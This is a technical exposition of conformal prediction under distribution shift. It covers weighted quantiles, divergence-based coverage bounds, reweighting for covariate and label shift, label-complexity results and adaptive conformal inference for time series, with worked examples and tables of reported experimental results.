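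Geometric weights also limit the coverage lost after a sudden change. If the distribution changed k steps ago and has been stable since, the coverage gap is at most ρᵏ. For ρ = 0.99, this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

A deployer can choose such weights with only a reasonable belief that older data are less relevant, but to compute the guarantee they also need ε or the date of the last change, which they seldom know.

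### What the weights achieved

Barber and colleagues tested the method at a 90% coverage target with full conformal prediction and linear regression. They averaged the results over 200 runs of 2,000 time points each. In one simulation the regression coefficients changed abruptly twice, and in another they drifted steadily. One version weighted only the scores, by 0.99ᵏ for a point k steps old. A second version also used these weights to fit the regression, so that the model adapted to recent data.

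They also used two real datasets. The first records electricity prices, demand and transfers in two Australian states between 1996 and 1999, and they predicted the transfers between the states. The second gives the change in Democratic votes from 2016 to 2020 in each US county. They used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the other 1,957, imitating an election night when the east reports first. Here the weights depended on how similar two counties' populations had been in 2016.

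| Data | Unweighted | Weighted scores | Weighted scores and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, i.i.d. | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Simulation, two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulation, steady drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity, true order | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Election | 74.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

The two electricity rows support the earlier warning about shuffled archives, because the unweighted method falls clearly short only when the data are in their true order. The 85.2% coverage in that order is an average over the series. Coverage was lower for a long stretch in the middle, when the transfers were noisier, and then recovered.

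Weighting only the scores widened the intervals, by 7% on the electricity data. Weighting the model as well made them 7% narrower than the unweighted ones, with better coverage. In the simulation with abrupt changes, the average width was 6.83 with weighted scores alone and 4.13 when the model was also weighted. Much of the benefit therefore came from adapting the model to the changing data, which weighting the scores cannot do.

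Weighting worked less well on the election data, where it recovered between half and two thirds of the lost coverage and left a gap of at least six percentage points. The weights were based on the assumption that counties with similar populations would shift their votes in similar ways, which seems to have been only partly true.

The theory does not explain how well the weights did in the simulation with abrupt changes. For ρ = 0.99, the bound ρᵏ does not guarantee even 80% coverage until 230 steps after a change, but average coverage over the whole series was 88% or more. The experiments are evidence that recency weights can work on data like these, but not that a deployer could have predicted this from the bound.

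### Why total variation is often no help

Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate total variation distance without knowing the densities of the two distributions, and a deployer has only samples. The distance can also be close to 1 for reasons unrelated to prediction. If a replacement camera adds a faint but constant pattern to every image, the pattern distinguishes new images from old ones almost perfectly, so the distance is close to 1. The bound on the full data then guarantees nothing, even if the classifier ignores the pattern.

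Working with scores removes much of this problem, since a score is a single number. Barber and colleagues give an example in which the inputs form a time series but the noise in the answers is i.i.d. Swapping two complete data points detectably changes the distribution of the data, because each input depends on the one before. But the swap barely changes the distribution of a least-squares model's errors when the number of data points is much larger than the square of the number of input variables.

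Even for scores, total variation can greatly overstate the loss of coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) gives an example with m calibration scores fixed at evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 and a new score drawn uniformly from the same range. The new score has zero probability of equaling any of the fixed scores, so the total variation distance between its distribution and that of each calibration score is 1, and the bound for independent data allows a loss of almost 200 percentage points. But with m = 1,000, the ordinary threshold for a 90% target is the 901st score, 0.9005, and coverage is 90.05%.

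### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability over all possible events, but coverage depends only on events of the form "the score is at most t". The largest difference over these events is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the greatest vertical distance between the curves F_P and F_Q. It is never larger than the total variation distance.

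For independent, continuous scores with i.i.d. calibration data, Paul and Kuchibhotla prove that the coverage gap is at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance d_KS between the calibration and deployment scores. This follows from the exact formula, because d_KS is the largest difference between the two cumulative distribution curves, so their difference at T cannot exceed it. The improvement over the total variation bound varies. In the normal example there is none, because the two densities cross only once and both distances are therefore 0.194.

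The gain can be larger when the calibration scores are independent but have different distributions. Let d be the distance between the average of the calibration distributions and the deployment distribution, and let κᵢ be the distance for calibration score i alone. The coverage gap is then at most

d + (Σᵢ κᵢ²)(I_m + d),

where I_m is roughly (2 log m + 2)/m. Differences in opposite directions can cancel in the average, and the individual distances enter only as squares. Suppose 1,000 calibration scores each differ from the deployment distribution by κᵢ = 0.02, half of them in each direction, so that d is zero. The bound is then about 0.6 percentage points, while the total variation bound for independent data is at least four.

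This formula is still useless for the evenly spaced scores, whose individual distances are large. For a 90% target, Paul and Kuchibhotla handle such cases by raising the threshold from the 901st to the 935th of 1,000 scores. Coverage is then at least 90% minus 3d, or 89.85% in their example.

To estimate a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, a deployer needs scores from deployment, which can't be computed without the true answers. But a deployer who has those answers can count how often the prediction sets contain them. With 1,000 labelled cases, this estimate of coverage has a standard error of about one percentage point when coverage is near 90%, while a standard 95% confidence band for the whole curve F_Q extends 4.3 points either way. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound is therefore more useful for reasoning about an assumed shift, such as "errors will grow by at most a tenth", than for checking a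 shift that has already happened.

### Optimal transport and unlabelled data

Correia and Louizos tried to bound the loss of coverage without using the true answers. Their measure of loss is the total coverage gap, which is the absolute change in coverage averaged over all values of α from 0 to 1. It is at most the average vertical distance between the curves F_P and F_Q at a random calibration score. A looser bound is the highest density of the calibration scores times the 1-Wasserstein distance. For scores, this distance is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, and it equals the area between the two curves.

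Averaging over α can understate the coverage lost at the target a deployer has chosen. In the normal example with errors 50% larger, the total coverage gap is 12.6 percentage points, but the loss at a 90% target is 17.3 points. The Wasserstein version gives 31.8 points for the same total gap.

These two bounds still require labelled deployment data. For classification, Correia and Louizos remove this requirement by using the range of possible scores for each input. The classifier gives every possible label a score, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. If a three-label classifier gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is one minus the probability, the true label's score is 0.3, 0.8 or 0.9. The lowest and highest scores over many unlabelled inputs give two curves with F_Q between them, and these curves give a bound on the total coverage gap.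 The deployer needs only a labelled calibration set, a sample of deployment inputs and a finite list of labels.

The range is usually wide. An input's highest score is below the threshold only if its prediction set contains every label, and its lowest score is below the threshold whenever the set contains any label. The two curves therefore bound coverage only between the share of sets that contain every label and the share that contain at least one. For a useful classifier, the first share is close to zero.

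Correia and Louizos also tried a narrower range, drawing labels from the model's own probabilities for the lower scores and uniformly at random for the higher ones. In their experiments, the true scores usually fell between the resulting curves, but this isn't guaranteed and could fail if the model is confidently wrong. They describe their bound for a single α as loose and of limited practical use, and mainly use the averaged bound as an objective for choosing calibration weights.

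Concept shift limits any method that bounds coverage loss from unlabelled deployment data. If the distribution of inputs stays the same and only the answers change, the unlabelled data look the same as before the shift. Without further assumptions, a bound computed from them has to allow for every possible change in the answers, including one that makes the prediction sets exclude the correct answer wherever that is possible.

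## Can reweighting or new labels restore the guarantee?

When deployment data differ from calibration data, a deployer can reweight the old labels to match the new cases or collect new labels. Reweighting can restore the full guarantee, but only if the deployer knows how the data have shifted.

### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to reweight when only the mix of inputs changes. The weight of an input x is its likelihood ratio w(x), which is how much more probable x is in deployment than in calibration. With split conformal prediction, the method works as follows:

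1. Score each calibration example as usual and give it the weight w(Xᵢ).
2. Give the new input its own weight w(x) and place that weight at infinity, because the new score is unknown.
3. Divide every weight by the sum of all n + 1 weights.
4. Take the weighted 1 − α quantile of the scores as threshold, as with the recency weights of the previous section.

The theorem then guarantees marginal coverage of at least 1 − α for any model, score and sample size. It requires i.i.d. calibration data, an independent new case and an unchanged relation between input and answer. Any input that can occur in deployment must also be possible in calibration. The deployer needs the ratio only up to a constant factor, which cancels in step 3.

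Unlike recency weights, likelihood-ratio weights depend on the inputs and lose no coverage, but the deployer has to know w.

### Why weighted exchangeability is enough

Suppose someone reveals all n + 1 data points, including the new one with its true answer, but not which of them is new. If the data are exchangeable, each point is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that point i is new is

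w(xᵢ) / Σⱼ w(xⱼ).

The joint density of the data with point i in the last position is the product of the calibration densities of all n + 1 points, multiplied by w(xᵢ). The product is the same for every arrangement, so it cancels, and the probability that point i is the new one is proportional to its weight. For example, if two points come from a group of weight 0.625 and one comes from a group of weight 2.5, the point with the larger weight is the new one with probability 2.5/3.75, or two thirds.

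The new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities, so it is at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the new score with infinity, as step 2 does, never changes whether the set contains the true answer.

Tibshirani and colleagues call data weighted exchangeable if their joint density is a product of one weight function per data point and a factor that doesn't depend on the order of the points. This condition is enough for the proof. Independent draws from different distributions satisfy it as long as the likelihood ratios exist, and so do some dependent data. In general, computing the probabilities requires summing over every ordering, which is infeasible for large n, but under covariate shift the sum reduces to the formula above.

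### What the weights cost

The system described earlier covers 95% of group A and 70% of group B, with 80% of the calibration cases in A. If deployment is half A and half B, its coverage falls to 82.5%. Reweighting gives each calibration case from A a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each case from B a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This raises the threshold until average coverage over the new mix is 90%, for instance with 98% coverage of A and 82% of B. Group B is still below 90% because the weights correct only the average.

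Weighting also makes the calibration set count for less. A common heuristic for its effective size is

n̂ = (Σᵢ w(Xᵢ))² / Σᵢ w(Xᵢ)².

With 800 calibration cases from A and 200 from B, the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640. For an ordinary system, going from 1,000 to 640 cases raises the standard deviation of coverage from 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points. In this example the standard deviation is actually about 1.4 percentage points, because the group with the larger weights also has more misses.

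At a 90% target, the prediction set becomes unbounded when the new input's weight, w(x), exceeds one ninth of the calibration set's total weight, because the calibration scores then hold less than 90% of the combined weight. Suppose group B made up 0.5% of calibration cases but half of deployment. Each case from B then has a weight of 100, against about 0.5 for each case from group A. A set of 1,000 calibration cases contains five from B on average, which is enough for a finite threshold. But about a quarter of such sets contain three or fewer, and the method then returns every possible answer for every input from B, which is reasonable when there is almost no evidence about half of the deployment cases.

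### The version for label shift

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas adapted the method to label shift in 2021. Their version weights each case by how much more often its answer occurs in deployment than in the calibration data. Because the new case's answer is unknown, the method tries each candidate answer in turn, weights the new case as if that answer were correct, and computes a separate threshold for each candidate.

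In the clinic example, influenza rises from 5% of patients to 40%, so the weights are 8 for influenza patients and 0.63 for all others. These weights reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 calibration patients to about 280.

The clinic can estimate the 40% without new diagnoses. Suppose its classifier flags 60% of influenza patients and 3% of the others. Under label shift, these two rates stay the same. If the classifier now flags 25.8% of all patients, the share q who have influenza must satisfy 0.60q + 0.03(1 − q) = 0.258, which gives q = 40%. But if the new strain produces different symptoms, the rates change and the estimate is wrong.

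### Estimating the ratio

Deployers rarely know the likelihood ratio for covariate shift, but they can estimate it from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives input x a probability p of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p).

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, with five input variables and a 90% coverage target. They split the data at random 5,000 times, each time fitting a linear regression on a quarter of the data and calibrating on another quarter. They drew a shifted test set from the remaining half, favouring some values of two inputs.

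| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | not shifted | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | shifted | 82.2% |
| True weights | shifted | 90.8% |
| Weights estimated by logistic regression | shifted | 91.0% |
| Weights estimated by random forests | shifted | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between splits when the data were shifted and the true weights were used than when there was no shift. The smaller effective sample size, n̂, explains the difference, because coverage varied by almost the same amount when an unweighted method used only n̂ calibration points.

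The test was favourable to estimation because it had only five inputs and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Random forests sometimes gave much wider intervals. In about 2% of cases they produced a probability of exactly 1, which means an infinite weight, so the researchers had to limit the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

The weights are easier to estimate when the shift comes from one simple variable. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with different shares of men and women. If the men's measurements follow the same distribution at both hospitals, and so do the women's, the weights depend only on those shares, however many measurements each patient has.

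*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) allows for error in the weights. When the weights are known, the method keeps each calibration case with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest possible weight. The cases kept are a random sample from the deployment distribution, so the raised threshold for a single calibrated system applies to them. In the two-group example, this keeps every case from B and a quarter of those from A, or 400 of the 1,000. When the deployer has only an interval for each weight, the method guards against the worst combination of weights within the intervals. In the paper's tests, it kept errors within the 10% limit on all nine image shifts, while earlier methods did not. But to get valid intervals from data, the deployer must assume that the input distributions are smooth.

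### No guarantee when the ratio is unknown

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) show this in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* for methods that use labelled calibration data and unlabelled deployment inputs. If such a method has at least 1 − α coverage in deployment under every covariate shift with continuous inputs and answers, then its set contains almost any given value y with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the actual distribution. If the answer can be any real number, the expected length of the set is infinite. For example, a courier's 90% interval would have to include a delivery time of three weeks for at least nine parcels in ten, if such a delay is possible.

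*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves the corresponding result for guarantees about a single calibrated system. If the guarantee is 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the set must contain almost any given value with probability at least 85%.

Both proofs rely on a theorem about conditional independence that Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters published in 2020. Covariate shift is the hypothesis that, once the input is known, whether a case comes from calibration or deployment gives no further information about its answer. A valid prediction set provides a test that rejects this hypothesis when the true answer to a deployment case lies outside the set. If the hypothesis is true, the test rejects it with probability at most α.

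Shah and Peters showed that, for continuous data, a test with this property for every distribution satisfying the hypothesis also rejects with probability at most α under every distribution that violates it. Suppose all deployment answers lie very close to one value y, whatever the input. The calibration data and the unlabelled inputs are the same as before, so the prediction sets are too. Since the test rejects with probability at most α, the sets must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.

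As an extreme case, suppose the answer depends on whether the input's ninth decimal digit is odd or even, and that this digit is odd in almost all calibration inputs but even in almost all deployment inputs. This is formally a covariate shift, but the calibration answers reveal almost nothing about deployment, and no realistic sample would expose the pattern.

The theorem does not apply when inputs fall into a few known types, such as groups A and B. A deployer can then count how often each type occurs and calculate a valid margin of error for the weights.

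### Doubly robust calibration

Both papers settle for coverage that approaches the target as the samples grow, and both reduce the damage from estimation error by estimating two things. One is the weight w(x). The other is m(θ, x), the probability that the score at input x is at most θ. They combine them in an estimate of deployment coverage at threshold θ:

average of m(θ, x) over deployment inputs + average of w(x) × [1{score ≤ θ} − m(θ, x)] over calibration cases.

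The first average is the prediction from the score model m, and the second uses real labels to correct the model's errors. Yang and colleagues then choose the smallest θ at which the estimate reaches 1 − α.

In the two-group system at its old threshold, true coverage on the new mix is 82.5%. Suppose the score model wrongly predicts 97% coverage for A and 85% for B, or 91% on average. With the right weights, the correction is 0.8 × 0.625 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 2.5 × (−0.15) = −0.085, which brings the estimate to exactly 82.5%. If the score model is right and the weights are wrong, the corrections average zero within each group, so the estimate is still 82.5%. With these wrong predictions and all weights set to 1, the estimate is 86.4%, which is still too high but closer to the true coverage than the score model's 91% or the 90% from unweighted calibration.

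This property is called double robustness. The remaining error is at most proportional to the product of the errors in w and m, so two moderately good estimates can give a very good threshold. An earlier method by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès has an error on the order of the smaller of those two errors.

Qiu and colleagues use the same idea to find a threshold at which confidence in a single system's coverage approaches the stated level. Their method reached the intended coverage in simulations and on HIV risk data from South Africa, where the labelled cases came from urban and rural communities and the new cases came from the edges of cities. Neither method can give a sample size at which its guarantee becomes exact, because the impossibility theorem holds for every sample size.

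### When the answers have changed

Under concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes. Weights based on inputs do not correct for this change, and unlabelled inputs do not reveal it. Without deployment labels, any one label could be the true label for every new case, so a method must include each label at least 90% of the time to guarantee 90% coverage. With ten labels, its prediction sets therefore contain at least nine labels on average.

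*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies the stricter goal of 90% coverage within every class of true answers. It argues by comparing two possible worlds with the same labelled calibration data and the same deployment inputs.

Suppose a hospital wants at least 90% coverage among patients who have a certain disease. A tenth of its new scans look unusual, and the model gives the disease a high score, meaning a poor fit, on all of them. Another tenth are typical scans of patients with the disease, with lower scores. If none of the unusual scans show the disease, a low threshold is enough. If all of them do, they make up half of the disease cases, and the method must include the disease in its prediction sets for at least 80% of them to reach 90% coverage.

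The method receives the same data in both worlds, so it must do the same in the first, where the disease label is wrong on every unusual scan. That adds a useless label to at least 8% of all scans. Neither using more unlabelled scans nor randomising the method changes this. Han and colleagues note that their result does not rule out label-free methods when an assumption, such as covariate or label shift, connects the old answers to the new ones.

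### How many new labels are needed

Restoring average coverage takes fairly few new labels. A deployer who labels 100 deployment cases and recalibrates on them regains the ordinary guarantee, and the coverage achieved has a standard deviation of three percentage points, regardless of the number of classes.

Setting a separate threshold for each of K classes takes far more labels. Han and colleagues propose an audit that collects labelled deployment cases from each class and raises each threshold enough to be confident that all the classes meet the target at once. The classes share the permitted failure probability δ, so the audit allows each class a δ/(2K) chance of falling below the target. With 60 classes, a 90% target and 95% overall confidence, the audit needs at least 74 labels per class for the thresholds to be finite.

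Accurate thresholds cost more. If ε is the largest acceptable error in any threshold, the total number of labels must grow in proportion to

K ε⁻² log K,

or ε⁻² log K per class, when the deployer fixes the number from each class in advance. The same rate applies if ε is the largest acceptable excess of coverage over the target. For coverage between 90% and 95% in each of 60 classes, the audit needs roughly 1,200 labels per class, or 72,000 in total. Halving the tolerance quadruples these numbers. Ten times as many classes would raise the number per class by only about 30%.

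The upper bound follows from the binomial distribution. To prove the lower bound, Han and colleagues arrange the classes in pairs and give each pair a hidden sign. Flipping the sign swaps the score distributions of the two classes, whose correct thresholds differ by slightly more than 2ε. A method that gets every threshold right to within ε therefore identifies every sign. This is like finding which way each of K/2 slightly biased coins leans. One coin takes about ε⁻² tosses, and the factor log K comes from having to get every coin right.

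Labelling cases as they arrive requires even more of them, because rare classes seldom appear. In a simulation with 345 classes, the audit needed 91 labels from each class. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling 345 × 91 random cases still left 59% of the thresholds infinite on average.

### What the old labels achieved on real shifts

Han and colleagues also measured how well the old labels work without an audit. They used models that recognise human actions from recorded body movements, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. All thresholds were set from old labels with a 90% target. Each entry below gives the result with one threshold for all classes, then with a separate threshold for each class.

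| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst tenth of classes | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 73.5% → 81.0% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Actions, new camera angle | 60 | 92.4% → 92.8% | 82.6% → 89.7% | 4.2 → 5.2 |
| Actions, different sensor | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Photographs, added noise | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 56.4% → 70.6% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
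| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 81.5% → 89.3% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

Separate thresholds helped the weakest classes in four of the six cases. They made no difference when the sensor changed, and on the sketches they made the worst tenth worse while nearly tripling the size of the prediction sets. Nothing in the old labels indicated beforehand which would happen.

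A few new labels can give worse coverage than many old ones. In an experiment on actions by new people, separate thresholds set from 19 new labels per class gave 75.7% coverage in the worst tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% from about 334 old labels per class. It took about 42 new labels per class, or 2,500 in total, to match the old ones. The audit, which has a stronger guarantee, returned prediction sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary recalibration at 79 labels per class and 2.3 times as large at 149.

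### Guarding against the worst shift

A deployer without new labels can instead make prediction sets large enough to maintain coverage under any shift up to a stated size. Maxime Cauchois and colleagues developed such a method in 2020, measuring the shift with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of difference between distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method allows the relationship between inputs and labels to change, and it needs no deployment data.

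For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, suppose a threshold has coverage b on the old data and c after the shift. If the divergence of the new distribution from the old is at most ρ, then

c log(c/b) + (1 − c) log((1 − c)/(1 − b)) ≤ ρ.

The deployer picks the smallest b for which this inequality rules out any c below 90%. In the earlier example of normal errors that grow by half, the divergence is 0.22, and b has to be 99.55%. The threshold rises from 1.645 to 2.84 times the original standard deviation, although 2.47 would be enough for this shift. Coverage is about 94% if the shift happens and 99.55% if it doesn't.

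Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) use the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which is easier to interpret. It allows most scores to move by a limited amount and a small share to change arbitrarily. If the courier firm believes that errors will grow by at most two minutes on all but 3% of deliveries, it can take the 93% quantile of the errors in a large calibration set and add two minutes. If the firm is right, coverage stays at or above 90%.

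Both methods require the deployer to guess the size of the shift, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that guess.

### Calibrating on the model's own answers

Pseudo-labelling treats the classifier's top answer for each deployment input as the true label and calibrates on these labels. This adapts to the new inputs, but the top answer always has the lowest score, so the threshold tends to be too low. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* proves that coverage falls below the target by at most the classifier's error rate on the new data. With an 80% target and a classifier that is wrong 30% of the time, the guaranteed coverage is only 50%.

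To bound the loss without new labels, the paper assumes that each class stays as common as before and that its inputs move only a limited distance. It also assumes that the classifier's margin, the true label's lead over its closest rival, changes gradually with the input.

The paper's score is the negative of this margin, so a finite threshold gives sets with at most one label. Coverage therefore cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. To fix this, the method replaces the pseudo-label with a random label wherever the classifier is uncertain. Random labels have higher scores, which raises the threshold. The method decides how much to randomise by checking coverage on old labelled data.

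The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR), with altered appearance and added noise. The target was 80%, and the average number of labels per set is in brackets:

| Data and noise level | Old labels | Pseudo-labels | Partly random pseudo-labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72.1% (0.7) | 78.4% (0.8) | 90.1% (1.0) | 79.8% (0.8) |
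| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9% (0.4) | 33.4% (0.8) | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% (0.9) | 49.5% (0.8) | 90.9% (3.8) | 79.8% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% (4.5) | 42.0% (0.8) | 93.1% (15.2) | 79.6% (5.8) |

Plain pseudo-labels did worse than the old labels on both sets of photographs. The partly random version always improved on them, as the paper proves it must, but its coverage ranged from 52.5% to 93.1% for the same 80% target. Its prediction sets were more than twice as large as necessary on CIFAR-100 and less than half the necessary size on the noisiest digits. Without new labels, a deployer could not reliably tell whether the sets were too large or too small.

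## What survives when data arrive in time order or react to the model?

For many deployed models, the true answer becomes available soon after each prediction. A courier firm, for example, knows by evening how long each delivery took. A method can use these answers to correct itself, but data collected over time depend on one another, and sometimes on the model's own decisions.

### Dependence without drift

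A time series is stationary if any stretch of it has the same joint distribution as any other stretch of the same length. Suppose storms slow the courier's deliveries for several days at a time, but are no more common this year than last. The errors then have the same distribution every day, but they are not exchangeable, because today's error resembles yesterday's more than last month's, and shuffling the days would destroy that pattern.

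Split conformal prediction often works well on such data anyway. A long calibration set includes many storms and many calm spells, so the 90% quantile of its scores is close to the population's, and the new score comes from that same population.

Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, turned this intuition into a bound. They measure dependence with a mixing coefficient, β(τ). It compares the parts of the series before and after a gap of τ steps, and equals the total variation distance between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. For a stationary series, n calibration points and a score fixed in advance,

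coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)].

As in the rank argument, the proof treats each point in turn as the newest. It removes τ consecutive points from the series and swaps the two remaining pieces, so that an earlier point comes last. If the pieces are nearly independent, the swap barely changes the joint distribution, and the term 2β(τ) covers the difference. Removing τ scores changes the threshold's rank only slightly, which accounts for the term τ/(n + 1). The earlier bound from Barber and colleagues is based on swapping two single points instead. It can be large for a dependent series because the swap breaks the dependence between each of those points and its neighbours.

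In one simulation by Barber and Pananjady, each error is the sum of the latest random shock and the t shocks before it. Errors more than t steps apart share no shocks, so β(t) = 0 and the loss is at most t/(n + 1). With t = 10 and n = 1,000 calibration points, this bound is about one percentage point.

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues had earlier proved a weaker bound, with √(τ/n) in place of τ/n, in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022). Ignoring constants and logarithms, it allows a loss of ten percentage points of coverage in the same example. They also proved a guarantee for the share of answers that one system covers over a whole test period. For a 90% target, some stationary series lose more than a fifth of the coverage that Barber and Pananjady's bound allows them to lose, so that bound can't be improved much.

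Forecasting models usually take the last few observations as inputs. If a model uses the last L, the first term of the bound becomes (τ + L)/(n − L + 1), which is still small when the calibration set is long. Training the model on the data just before the calibration set adds another small loss, because the first calibration points resemble the training data.

Coverage falls far only when dependence is extreme. Oliveira and colleagues simulated series in which each value is λ times the previous one, plus noise, and predicted each value from the 11 before it. With a 90% target, coverage stayed above 89% for λ up to 0.99, where a shock takes 69 steps to lose half its effect. Coverage fell to 81% at λ = 0.999, where a shock takes about 690 steps to lose half its effect, and to 77% at λ = 0.9999.

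To use these results, the deployer has to judge how large β(τ) is, and that judgement is hard to check because nobody observes β(τ) directly. The results also describe averages over many possible series. In any one series, the courier's misses will still cluster in the stormy weeks.

### Adaptive conformal inference

If the series also drifts, the bound no longer applies. Recency weights can reduce the loss, but their guarantee depends on how fast the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that needs no such knowledge. It adjusts the miscoverage level after every answer:

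1. At step t, use the 1 − αₜ quantile of the past scores as the threshold and return the prediction set.
2. Observe the true answer. Let errₜ be 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise.
3. Set αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where γ is a small step size.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. The method returns every possible answer if αₜ falls below 0 and the empty set if αₜ rises above 1.

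The guarantee follows from two facts. The first is that αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each step changes it by less than γ. A miss is impossible when αₜ is below 0, so it rises at the next step, and a miss is certain when αₜ is above 1, so it falls.

The second fact is that the updates add up. After T steps,

αₜ has moved from α₁ to αT₊₁ = α₁ + γ Σₜ (α − errₜ).

Dividing by γT shows that the gap between the average error and α is exactly |α₁ − αT₊₁| / (γT). Since αT₊₁ lies between −γ and 1 + γ, this gap is at most

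(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T), or 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000.

These figures come from the case where the sets cover too often, which is harmless. Misses exceed the expected count by (α₁ − αT₊₁)/γ, which is at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, so the average miss rate is at most 12.1% after 1,000 steps and 10.2% after 10,000.

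The derivation doesn't use probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses after seeing the earlier prediction sets.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, using a standard financial model refitted on the last 1,250 trading days, and measured coverage over moving 500-day windows. With a fixed α, coverage moved far from 90%, and the method failed on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage varied no more than it would if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of missing. The adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks they examined, but they highlighted four because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so the benefit for a typical stock is probably smaller.

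The choice of score still mattered. When they stopped dividing the error by the predicted volatility, coverage swung widely even with the adaptive rule.

### What a long-run average leaves out

The everything-or-nothing predictor described earlier, with nine full sets for every empty one, achieves the same guarantee without using any data, as Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. Its count of misses is never more than one away from the target, whereas the adaptive bound allows a difference of 181. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a predictor as a baseline.

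Under some shifts, the adaptive method turns into this trivial predictor. Suppose the courier takes quantiles from a fixed set of past errors, and a bridge closes, so that every new error is larger than any in the set. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the method misses 23 times in a row. By then αₜ is below 0, so the method returns infinite intervals until αₜ rises back to 0, when it misses again. After that, about nine infinite intervals follow each miss. Adding new errors to the calibration set, as Gibbs and Candès did with the share prices, would break the cycle.

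Misses can cluster much more than this. Suppose traffic is so light before the closure that 1,800 intervals in a row contain the true time. This raises αₜ from 0.1 to 1 and shrinks the intervals to almost nothing. When the bridge closes, the next 223 intervals all miss. The miss rate over all 2,023 deliveries is only 11%, which is within the bound.

A guarantee for each step would rule this out, but *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that, for arbitrary data, a method with such a guarantee would essentially have to return the whole answer space every time.

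### Choosing the step size

A larger step size limits long runs of misses. Because αₜ never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ, the gap over any window of m steps, wherever it begins, is at most (1 + 2γ)/(γm). The price is that the sets also react more to chance. If the data are i.i.d. and the quantiles are exact, the miss rate of the current set varies around α with a standard deviation of about √(γα(1 − α)/2). For a 90% target, this gives:

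| Step size γ | Largest gap over any 1,000 steps | Misses in a row, from αₜ = 0.1, before the set contains everything | Standard deviation of current coverage on i.i.d. data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20.2 points | 23 | 1.5 points |
| 0.02 | 5.2 points | 6 | 3.0 points |
| 0.05 | 2.2 points | 3 | 4.7 points |

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 because it kept αₜ fairly stable while still adapting to the shifts they saw. In a simplified model of drift, they found that the step size that minimises their error bound is the square root of twice the average change per step in the ideal αₜ. Deployers rarely know this average change. The formula gives a step size of 0.005 if the change is 0.0000125 and about 0.045 if it is 0.001.

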